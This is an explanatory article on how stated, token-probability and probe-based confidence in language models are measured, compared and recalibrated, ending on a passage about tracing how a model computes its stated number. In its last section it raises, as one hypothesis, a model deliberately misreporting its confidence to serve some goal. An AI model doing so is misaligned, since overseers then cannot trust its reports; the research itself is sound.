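# Which confidence signal to trust when a language model's stated and internal confidence disagree

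## The three confidence signals and how they are scored

A large language model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. An overseer, the person or program that has to act on the answer, can get this number in three ways, which often give different results: ask the model for it, compute it from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, or train a small classifier to predict it from the model's internal activity.

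Suppose a user asks a model which mutant form of the protein KRAS the cancer drug sotorasib acts on. The model answers "KRAS G12D" and, when asked how sure it is, writes 95%. The words of the answer had an average probability of 0.6, and the classifier outputs 0.4. If a clinic accepts any answer that scores above 0.8, this one passes on stated confidence but fails on the other two signals.

There are several ways to handle an answer when confidence in it is too low. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wanted automated diagnosis systems to hand control to a human doctor. The system can also abstain, or the overseer can sample more answers and see whether they agree. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, adds fetching more documents, calling an external tool and spending more computation. For agents, models that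 take many steps on their own, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ask when to trust the system and when it should defer, re-plan, ask or stop. If the confidence score is inaccurate, wrong answers may get through or people may spend time checking right ones.

### Where each number comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains for non-specialists how the model processes them. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers, usually thousands of them) and passes it through a series of computations called layers. Each layer changes the vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vectors inside the network are called its activations. From the final vector at the last token, the model computes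 a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized or linguistic confidence, is read from the model's text alone. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) prompts the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a score from 0 to 10 and divides it by ten. For closed models, stated confidence is often the only signal available, and it was the only one Kale could use for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its drawback is that the model generates "95%" as it does any other text, so the number doesn't necessarily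 match how often the model is right.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. If an answer $s$ to a prompt $x$ has tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$, its probability is the product

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Say "KRAS G12D" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The product is 0.216. Products shrink as answers get longer, so a long correct answer can easily score below a short wrong one. Kim and Kang therefore use the length-normalized version, the geometric mean, which is the $N$-th root of the product. Here that is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6.

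*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that length normalization has had empirical success but has little theoretical justification. In the KRAS answer, the letter that determines whether the answer is correct had a probability of 0.3, but the two undisputed tokens pull the average up. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is one letter, and Zhang and colleagues use the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. Kim and Kang found that the token confidence of the same answer also changes with the text that precedes it.

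Probe confidence requires access to the activations and a supply of graded answers. The linear classifier probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced it as a way to study what the layers of a network contribute. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and saves an activation vector $h$ for each one. The model stays frozen throughout. The probe itself is a logistic regression:

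$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probe multiplies each entry of $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$ (the bias), and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −0.4 gives 0.4, the value in the sotorasib case. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and bias that bring its outputs close to the right/wrong labels on part of the data. The rest of the data is used to test it.

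The best activations to use have to be found by experiment. Kale took the vector at the last token and fitted separate probes at every eighth layer, using 60% of 1,800 examples per subject area. The information was usually easiest to extract around layers 16 to 24, and calibration often got worse toward the end of the network. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, pool the activations of many tokens, most simply by averaging them, because pooling recovers information that no single position retains.

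### P(True) and agreement between samples

Some measures fall between or outside these three signals. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and one of its own answers, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". It is a token probability for a verdict on the answer rather than for the answer itself. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples helped, mostly by improving calibration and less by separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking for a verdict also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

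The same study includes a precursor to the correctness probe called P(IK), for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. P(IK) comes from an extra output on the network. Training that output also updated the rest of the model, so P(IK) is not a readout of a frozen network. After training on trivia questions, it was well calibrated on new trivia but often badly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion.

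Another approach is to sample the same question several times. *Confidence over Time* (2026) describes self-consistency, which takes agreement among the sampled answers as the confidence, and semantic entropy as its more formal successor. Counting agreement is awkward in free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues put two sampled answers in one group if each implies the other, add up the probabilities within each group $c$, and compute

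$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the probability falls on one meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads across more meanings. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy is only 0.33, because the two Paris answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9.

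The sotorasib question comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes answered G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and semantic entropy is well suited to detecting them. Over 30 combinations of tasks and models, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790 (on this measure, defined below, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Ordinary entropy reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a classifier on the model's final hidden state 0.687. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. The method also has a limit that applies to any model. If the model had learned "G12D" from bad training data, every sample would agree, and semantic entropy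 would be near 0 on a wrong answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging a confidence signal requires many answers, because a single answer can be right or wrong whether its confidence score is 0.95 or 0.4.

A score is calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

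where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

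A score of zero is best. Researchers can set the bins in different ways. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

Discrimination concerns only the order of the answers. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The Brier score mixes both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

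$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a score that gives 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. Confident errors are expensive: 0.95 on a wrong answer adds 0.9025 to the sum, and on a right answer 0.0025.

Ten invented answers, six of them correct, show how the measures can come apart.

| Answers | Correct? | Stated confidence | Token confidence |
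|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 5 | yes | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 6 | yes | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 7 | no | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8–10 | no | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The first score, ECE, is much better for token confidence than for stated confidence. The five answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are all correct, a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy. Only one of the five at 0.85 is correct, a gap of 0.65. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.35. For token confidence, four of the five answers at 0.75 are correct and two of the five at 0.45, so both gaps are 0.05 and the ECE is also 0.05.

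AUROC is computed over the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, with each tie counting as half. Stated confidence is higher for the correct answer in 20 pairs and tied in 4, which gives 22/24, or 0.92. Token confidence is higher for the correct answer in 12 pairs, tied in 10 and lower in 2, which gives 17/24, or 0.71. Stated confidence does better on AUROC, but token confidence has the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.29.

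The better signal here depends on how it is used. An overseer with time to check five answers by hand should use stated confidence, because the five lowest-scored answers, at 0.85, include all four errors. Checking the five with token confidence of 0.45 would miss the error in answer 7. But if the overseer accepts every answer above 0.7, token confidence is better, because only five answers pass and one is wrong, whereas all ten pass on stated confidence, including the four errors.

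A bad scale is the easier of the two faults to repair. Recalibration uses labelled answers to fit a rule that maps raw scores to observed accuracy without changing their order. In the table, a rule that maps 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0.2 lowers the ECE of stated confidence to 0 and its Brier score to 0.08, and leaves its AUROC at 0.92. (Ten answers are far too few to fit such a rule, and a fair test needs answers that were not used to fit it.) No order-preserving rule can raise the AUROC of token confidence. Guo and colleagues tested several recalibration methods on image and text classifiers. Platt scaling passes the raw score $z$ through $\sigma(az+b)$ with fitted $a$ and $b$. Temperature scaling, a variant with one fitted number, was often the most effective. These methods assume that new answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which an overseer has to check.

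A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for choosing which answers to check. For example, a score that gives 0.6 to all ten answers in the table has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

Sarfati and colleagues give a real example, a model that forecasts news events. Over 3,020 forecasts, stated and probe confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The stated numbers were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 against 0.044 for the probe, and forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time. The probe's advantage is in calibration, and recalibrating the stated numbers might well remove it.

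### The training stages behind the signals

All three signals depend on how developers trained the model. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and each step adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training is all the training that follows.

Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts with good responses. The model learns to imitate these responses, including any expressions of certainty or doubt in them.

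In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and does much of the rating. Because training rewards approval, it can reinforce an answer's tone as well as its accuracy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a math problem with the answer key. The reward is usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Sarfati and colleagues note that this treats a confident error the same as a cautious guess.

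### Why neither internal measure is the model's belief

Neither internal number can be taken as what a model really believes, as opposed to what it states. Token confidence measures how likely the model is to write a given answer. A widespread misconception can get a high probability because many people have written it down, and a correct answer can get a low one because it can be phrased in many ways. Zhang and colleagues, who compare stated confidence with token probabilities across 30 models, explicitly decline to treat those probabilities as ground truth about uncertainty.

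A probe predicts the label it was trained on, in this case whether an answer is correct. If it is well calibrated, about four in ten answers that score 0.4 are correct. That is useful to an overseer whether or not anything in the network corresponds to doubt. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information. The probe may also have memorized its training data. One control is to retrain it on randomly assigned labels. If it still scores well, the original result reflects the probe more than the model.

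Correctness probes have their own confound, question difficulty. A probe that recognizes hard questions will get a good AUROC on a mix of easy and hard questions, even if it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues similarly worried that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knows.

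Truth probes, which classify statements as true or false, have a similar problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that reached over 80% accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after the probes had some training on other negations. They conclude that accuracy alone cannot identify a belief. They also require coherence (a statement and its negation should get opposite readings), uniformity (the same readout should work across subjects) and use (the model's output should depend on the representation). A correctness probe with a high AUROC on one benchmark meets at most the accuracy requirement.

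## Measuring the signals on the same answer

Stated and token confidence may disagree because of how they were measured. A researcher might ask a model for an answer and a confidence in one prompt, then compute the answer's token probabilities after a different prompt. The gap between the two numbers then reflects both the difference between the signals and the difference between the prompts. Separating these effects requires keeping the answer and its grade fixed and changing one measurement choice at a time.

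### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang measured stated and token confidence on the same answers. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and four subjects from MMLU (academic exams). Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers.

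Each model first answered the confidence prompt, which asks for a short guess and the probability that the guess is right. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label. They then placed the same guess after several other texts and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the guess's tokens. The model generates no new text in this step. The table below shows the averages over the 20 combinations. The AUROC of stated confidence is 0.702 in every row because the stated probabilities and the labels stay the same.

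| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question; the reply opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question and an instruction to give only a short guess; the reply opens with "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Confidence prompt without its request for a probability; the reply opens with "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
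| Full confidence prompt, which produced the answer; the reply opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Token confidence has a lower AUROC than stated confidence when measured after the bare question in the first row (0.568 against 0.702), but a higher one, 0.757, when measured after the prompt that produced the answers. Its AUROC rose between these two prompts in all 20 combinations, which a change of scale can't explain. The difference in AUROC between the two signals moved by 0.189 on average, more than its average size after the bare question (0.145).

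The winner changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under AUROC and in 8 under ECE, counting only cases where the 95% intervals support both verdicts. The AUROC count rises to 13 if the intervals are ignored.

The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same for the two prompts (0.309 and 0.308), but the errors went in opposite directions. After the bare question, mean token confidence was below the model's accuracy in 18 combinations. After the prompt that produced the answers, it was above accuracy in all 20. Which prompt gives the lower ECE therefore depends on how often the model is right. For example, a token confidence near 0.15 can look well calibrated just because the model is usually wrong. The prompt that produced the answers gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 0.5, and in none where it was below 0.5.

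Most of the improvement in ranking comes from the instruction to give a short guess, which raises the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when the reply opens with "Answer:". The request for a probability raises the mean but leaves the AUROC almost unchanged (0.759 and 0.757). Kim and Kang warn that the size of each step depends on the order of the edits. A plausible reason for the improvement is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of "Paris" as the first word partly measures how likely the model is to answer in one word. Leaving out the confidence request doesn't give a neutral baseline, because the second and third rows both leave it out and are far apart.

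The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker and less consistent in base models, which have had no post-training, though many of their replies were excluded for not following the format. With multiple-choice questions, where the model sees the options and replies with a letter, the difference in AUROC between the signals changed by only 0.043, and the same signal always had the higher AUROC.

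An overseer who wants to score a model's own answers would naturally use the prompt that produced them. To check that this doesn't apply only to the confidence prompt, Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction. Token confidence ranked those answers better under that instruction (0.775) than under the confidence prompt (0.730) or the bare question (0.573).

The level of the score doesn't carry over between prompts, however. When scored under the confidence prompt, answers generated under that prompt had a token confidence 0.187 higher, on average, than the same model's answers from the other prompt. When scored after a bare question, the two kinds of answer differed by only 0.008. A threshold set on a model's own answers is therefore too strict for answers from elsewhere. Recalibration doesn't carry over either. A rule fitted under one prompt and applied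 under the other gave a worse Brier score in all 20 combinations than a rule fitted and applied under the same prompt. The average difference was 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the method and direction.

The choice of which string to score can also change the result, even if the model stays the same. A comparison could compute the token probability of the reference answer from the answer key, even though the stated confidence and the label belong to the model's own answer. Under the confidence prompt, this substitution lowered mean token confidence from 0.732 to 0.273 and raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. An overseer can't use this improvement because they don't have the answer key.

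The grading rule also affects the comparison. Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer or was contained in one. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 on three of the question sets. When token confidence was measured after the bare question, the stricter rule moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favor of token confidence, because token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was mostly above it. When token confidence was measured under the prompt that produced the answer, both scores were already too high, and the comparison moved by only 0.005.

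### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

An overseer may also want a model to rate an answer that it didn't write. Kim and Kang tested this by filling in the guess themselves and letting the model write only the probability. The procedure itself had little effect, since mean stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination when they filled in the model's own guess.

Wording affected stated confidence more than correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the main form than in the first listed alternative, although both are correct. The models also used the main form much more often in their own answers. They stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of these pairs, both answers received the same number, and in 22% the wrong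 answer received a higher one. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form of the correct answer on TriviaQA, the models stated 0.019 less confidence in it than in the wrong answer, on average.

On questions that a model had got wrong, its stated confidence was about as high for its own wrong answer as for the correct one. Stated confidence fell to 0.183 for the answer to an unrelated question, so it responds to the supplied answer, but mostly by ruling out answers that make no sense. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related weakness: confidence methods that do well on calibration or discrimination may still fail to react when the meaning of the answer changes.

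### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found agreement among samples a better signal than stated confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token confidence a better signal than stated confidence. The studies compared different things, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

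Many of the models that Tian and colleagues tested were closed and gave no token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one to estimate confidence. Their result is therefore about agreement between samples and doesn't directly concern token confidence.

These results still conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues, who also measured agreement, but much of the conflict disappears when calibration and ranking are considered separately. On GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues tested the prompt that Tian and colleagues had recommended, which asks for several guesses with a probability for each. Its average calibration error (ECE) was 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement among five samples. Agreement was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.730 against 0.652. The tasks also differed. Tian and colleagues used factual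 questions, while agreement did best on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where its AUROC was 0.927, against 0.548 for a confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning. Wrong attempts at a calculation tend to end in different numbers, so disagreement is a useful sign of error.

Ni and colleagues measured token probabilities under a prompt that also asked the model to add "certain" or "uncertain". Prompts of this kind favored token confidence in Kim and Kang's experiment. Ni and colleagues also tuned a threshold for token confidence on labelled questions, whereas stated confidence had only two values and no tuning. Their main measure was the share of answers for which the verdict (confident or not) matched the grade (right or wrong). On Llama 2, token confidence scored 0.725 and stated confidence 0.451. But this model was right on only 29.6% of the questions, so calling every answer uncertain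 would have scored 0.704. The tuned threshold did nearly that, marking 88% of answers as uncertain. On ChatGPT, token confidence beat this trivial rule by more, scoring 0.674 against 0.577. Token confidence also generally correlated more strongly with correctness when no threshold was used, so tuning doesn't account for all of its advantage.

The studies also graded answers differently. Tian and colleagues had a GPT model judge whether two answers were equivalent, while Ni and colleagues checked whether the response contained the reference answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* warns that the difficulty of judging correctness can make a method look more or less effective than it is.

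Differences like these are hard to spot in published papers. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons, which used 15 methods in total, and found that only 11 of the 15 method descriptions fully specify the prompt used for the non-stated signal. Of those 11 prompts, five ask for confidence and six don't.

### Stated scores with few distinct values

Stated confidence is a coarse measure because models use very few numbers. Xiong and colleagues saw mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. In one test, GPT-4 stated 100% for every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but its stated confidence couldn't help identify the errors because it was the same for right and wrong answers.

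Newer models also tend to repeat a few confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 movie reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used eight different values and gave exactly 95 more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, which remained when the models reasoned first and when the scale was changed to 0 to 9.

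With so few values, an overseer has few thresholds to choose from. In the movie-review test, one threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next one up rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. Someone who needed 98% accuracy would have had to reject another 16% of the answers because the lower threshold fell 0.1 percentage points short.

Ties can also distort a published ranking of methods. Methods are commonly compared by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the overseer rejects more answers, starting with those of lowest confidence. When many scores are tied, the curve has only a few real points, and the researcher has to decide how to fill the gaps.

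Suppose 80 of 100 answers share the top score and 70% of these are right, while 40% of the other 20 are right. An overseer can keep all 100 answers, with an accuracy of 64%, or keep only the 80, with an accuracy of 70%. Because the 80 answers have the same score, the overseer could only reject some of them at random, which would leave accuracy at about 70%. Stepwise interpolation therefore keeps the curve flat until the next real threshold. Linear interpolation instead draws a straight line from 70% to 100%, the accuracy assigned by convention when no answers are left, as if rejecting more of the tied answers would steadily raise accuracy. The area under the curve is 0.81 with the linear method and 0.69 with the stepwise one.

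Merdjanovska and colleagues found differences of this size in practice. These are their averages for Qwen3-32B over four classification tasks:

| Confidence score | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Share of answers with the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, asking for two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
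| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement drops from first to last, and token confidence, which has almost no ties, rises from last to third. Published code often uses the linear method because a widely used library has no dedicated function for this curve, and its general-purpose function draws straight lines.

When token probabilities are available, there is a cheap way to break the ties. A model that writes "95" has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with an average over all the digits, weighted by their probabilities,

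$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,(10\,t_k + u_k),$$

where $t_k$ is the probability of the digit $k$ in the tens place and $u_k$ its probability in the units place. Say the model gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, and gives the units digit 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. The weighted value is 87 + 4 = 91, although the model wrote 95. The formula treats the digits as independent, which is an approximation.

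Weighting produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct values per task, where plain stated confidence had at most 12. In the movie-review test, the overseer could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. The stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four stated confidences, at a quarter of the cost. But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly moved. So weighting gives an overseer finer control over the threshold and adds little information about which answers are wrong. (The methods in this study didn't all use the same prompt, and AUARC also rises with accuracy, so small differences between them mean little.)

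### Choices in building a probe

A probe adds further choices, and trying many of them can make the probe look better than it is. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on their forecasting model at 36 layers, with three kinds of pooling and seven cut-off points in the text, which makes 756 combinations. The best of 756 results on a set of test questions will be partly luck. To avoid this, researchers can choose the probe on separate validation questions and use the test questions once, as Sarfati and colleagues did for two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. For the forecasting model, they justify their choice of probe with results from the test questions. Neighboring layers gave similar results, so the bias is probably small.

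How a probe pools activations across tokens affected calibration more than ranking. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, while a covariance probe uses how activations vary together across the text. On the forecasting model, both ranked answers about equally well, but only the attention probes were persistently overconfident. Since both were used on the same model, a probe's ECE depends partly on its design.

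A probe that reads activations only up to the end of the question gives the same score to every answer the model might go on to produce, so it can only pick up question difficulty. On the forecasting questions, such a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as the probe that read the full reasoning. But an overseer choosing between two answers to the same question needs a probe that also reads activations from after the question.

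When a dataset has several answers per question, they all have to go into the same data split. Otherwise the probe can be tested on questions from its training data and score well by memorizing how the model did on them. Uncertainty estimates also have to account for answers that share a question. Sarfati and colleagues, who had 3,020 forecasts on 302 questions, computed intervals by resampling whole questions.

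Finally, the text may reveal what the probe is supposed to predict. Sarfati and colleagues cut the text off before the final answer, but the models sometimes drafted an answer or wrote down a probability while still reasoning. A leaked probability is the more serious problem, because the probe can then pick up the same number it will be compared with. A leaked answer mainly affects the claim that the signal exists before the model commits to an answer. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these cases, 423 of 2,960 test responses remained for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe's advantage in AUROC was no longer distinguishable from zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 responses remained, and the probe still had an advantage.

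### Recalibrating every score on the same labels

Even with these precautions, comparing a probe's raw ECE with that of stated confidence is unfair. The probe was trained on right/wrong labels (11,835 for each GLM probe), so it learned calibration as part of that training, whereas stated confidence wasn't fitted to any labels for the task. If the probe has a lower ECE, that may show only that fitting to labels improves calibration.

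A small number of labels can greatly improve the calibration of stated confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using 200 labelled questions per task for recalibration. In the worst case, Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of school science questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.030 but left the AUROC at 0.516, because it didn't change the order of the scores. The recalibrated scores matched the model's overall accuracy closely but were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

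Temperature scaling replaces a confidence $c$ with $\sigma(\operatorname{logit}(c)/T)$, where $\operatorname{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$ and $T$ is positive. If $c$ is above 0.5, its logit is positive and stays positive when divided by $T$, so the result is also above 0.5. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, temperature scaling therefore can't reduce its ECE below 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Gemma3-1B that limit is 0.245, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262. Platt scaling avoids the limit because it also adds a constant to the scaled logit, which can bring the result below 0.5.

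Isotonic regression, another standard method, fits a step function that never decreases to the labels. It matched Platt scaling on ECE in Shen's tests but merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence values into 5.3, creating new ties. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applied four methods to linguistic confidence, token probability and semantic uncertainty. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, and isotonic regression was unstable with few labels.

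Recalibration can change which signal has the better ECE. Sarfati and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence on math problems, then tested it on competition problems unlike those used to train the probe. After isotonic recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token confidence, the next best signal.

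A ranking advantage like this one also comes from labels, because training on them lets the probe learn how to order the answers, while recalibrating the other scores doesn't change their order. An overseer with enough graded answers to train a probe does get this advantage, but for an overseer with only a few hundred, the fair comparison is with a probe trained on that many.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

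1. Generate the answers with the prompt and settings that the deployed system will use, and save the full text of the prompt.
2. Grade each answer once, with one written rule, and use that label for every score. Check a sample of the grades by hand.
3. Take the stated confidence that belongs to that exact answer. Record the scale and the number of distinct values the model uses.
4. Compute token confidence for the same answer string, under the prompt that produced it. Record how the token probabilities were combined.
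5. Divide the questions into four groups, for training the probe, choosing its design, recalibration and testing. Keep all answers to a question in one group.
6. Train the probe on text that ends before the final answer and any stated probability, and remove responses that leak either one earlier. Choose the layer, position and pooling on the second group. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score near 0.5 on AUROC.
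7. Recalibrate stated, token and probe confidence separately, with the same method and the same labelled answers from the third group. With a few hundred labels, use Platt scaling and check that the fitted slope is positive, because a negative slope reverses the order.
8. On the test group, report AUROC together with ECE or the Brier score, before and after recalibration. For accuracy-rejection curves, use stepwise interpolation.
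9. Compute an interval for the difference between two signals by resampling whole questions. Call one signal better only if the interval excludes zero.
10. Repeat the recalibration and the test whenever the prompt changes.

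## Why a model can state one confidence and represent another

Even in a fair comparison, a model can state 95% confidence in an answer that a probe on its activations scores at 40%. The cause may be poor readout, where the activations contain information about whether the answer is right, but the model bases its stated number on something else. It could also be deliberate misreporting, where that information reaches the step that produces the number, but the model writes a different number because this serves some goal. A stated number can also be wrong because of lost information, where the activations contain little information about whether the answer is right, so no number computed from them would be accurate. Telling these explanations apart requires tracing how the model arrives at its stated number.

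### From the answer to the stated number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. The model answered trivia questions. A second prompt showed it a question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

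A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating. If those activations influence the rating, the model must evaluate its answers without being asked to. Alternatively, it might evaluate the answer only at the final colon, when it has to produce a rating.

The researchers tested this by changing the activations at one position and one layer at a time. They averaged the activations for 25 answers with very high ratings and for 25 with very low ones, then steered the rating by adding or subtracting a small multiple of the difference between the two averages. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't reflect right versus wrong. At the line break, adding the multiple raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked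 best at layers 30 to 35.

In another experiment, the researchers hid the answer from the model by replacing its tokens with an average over other answers, and the model's confidence rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. The researchers also transplanted line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. It fell much more than it did in transplants between two highly rated questions, which controlled for the general disruption a transplant causes.

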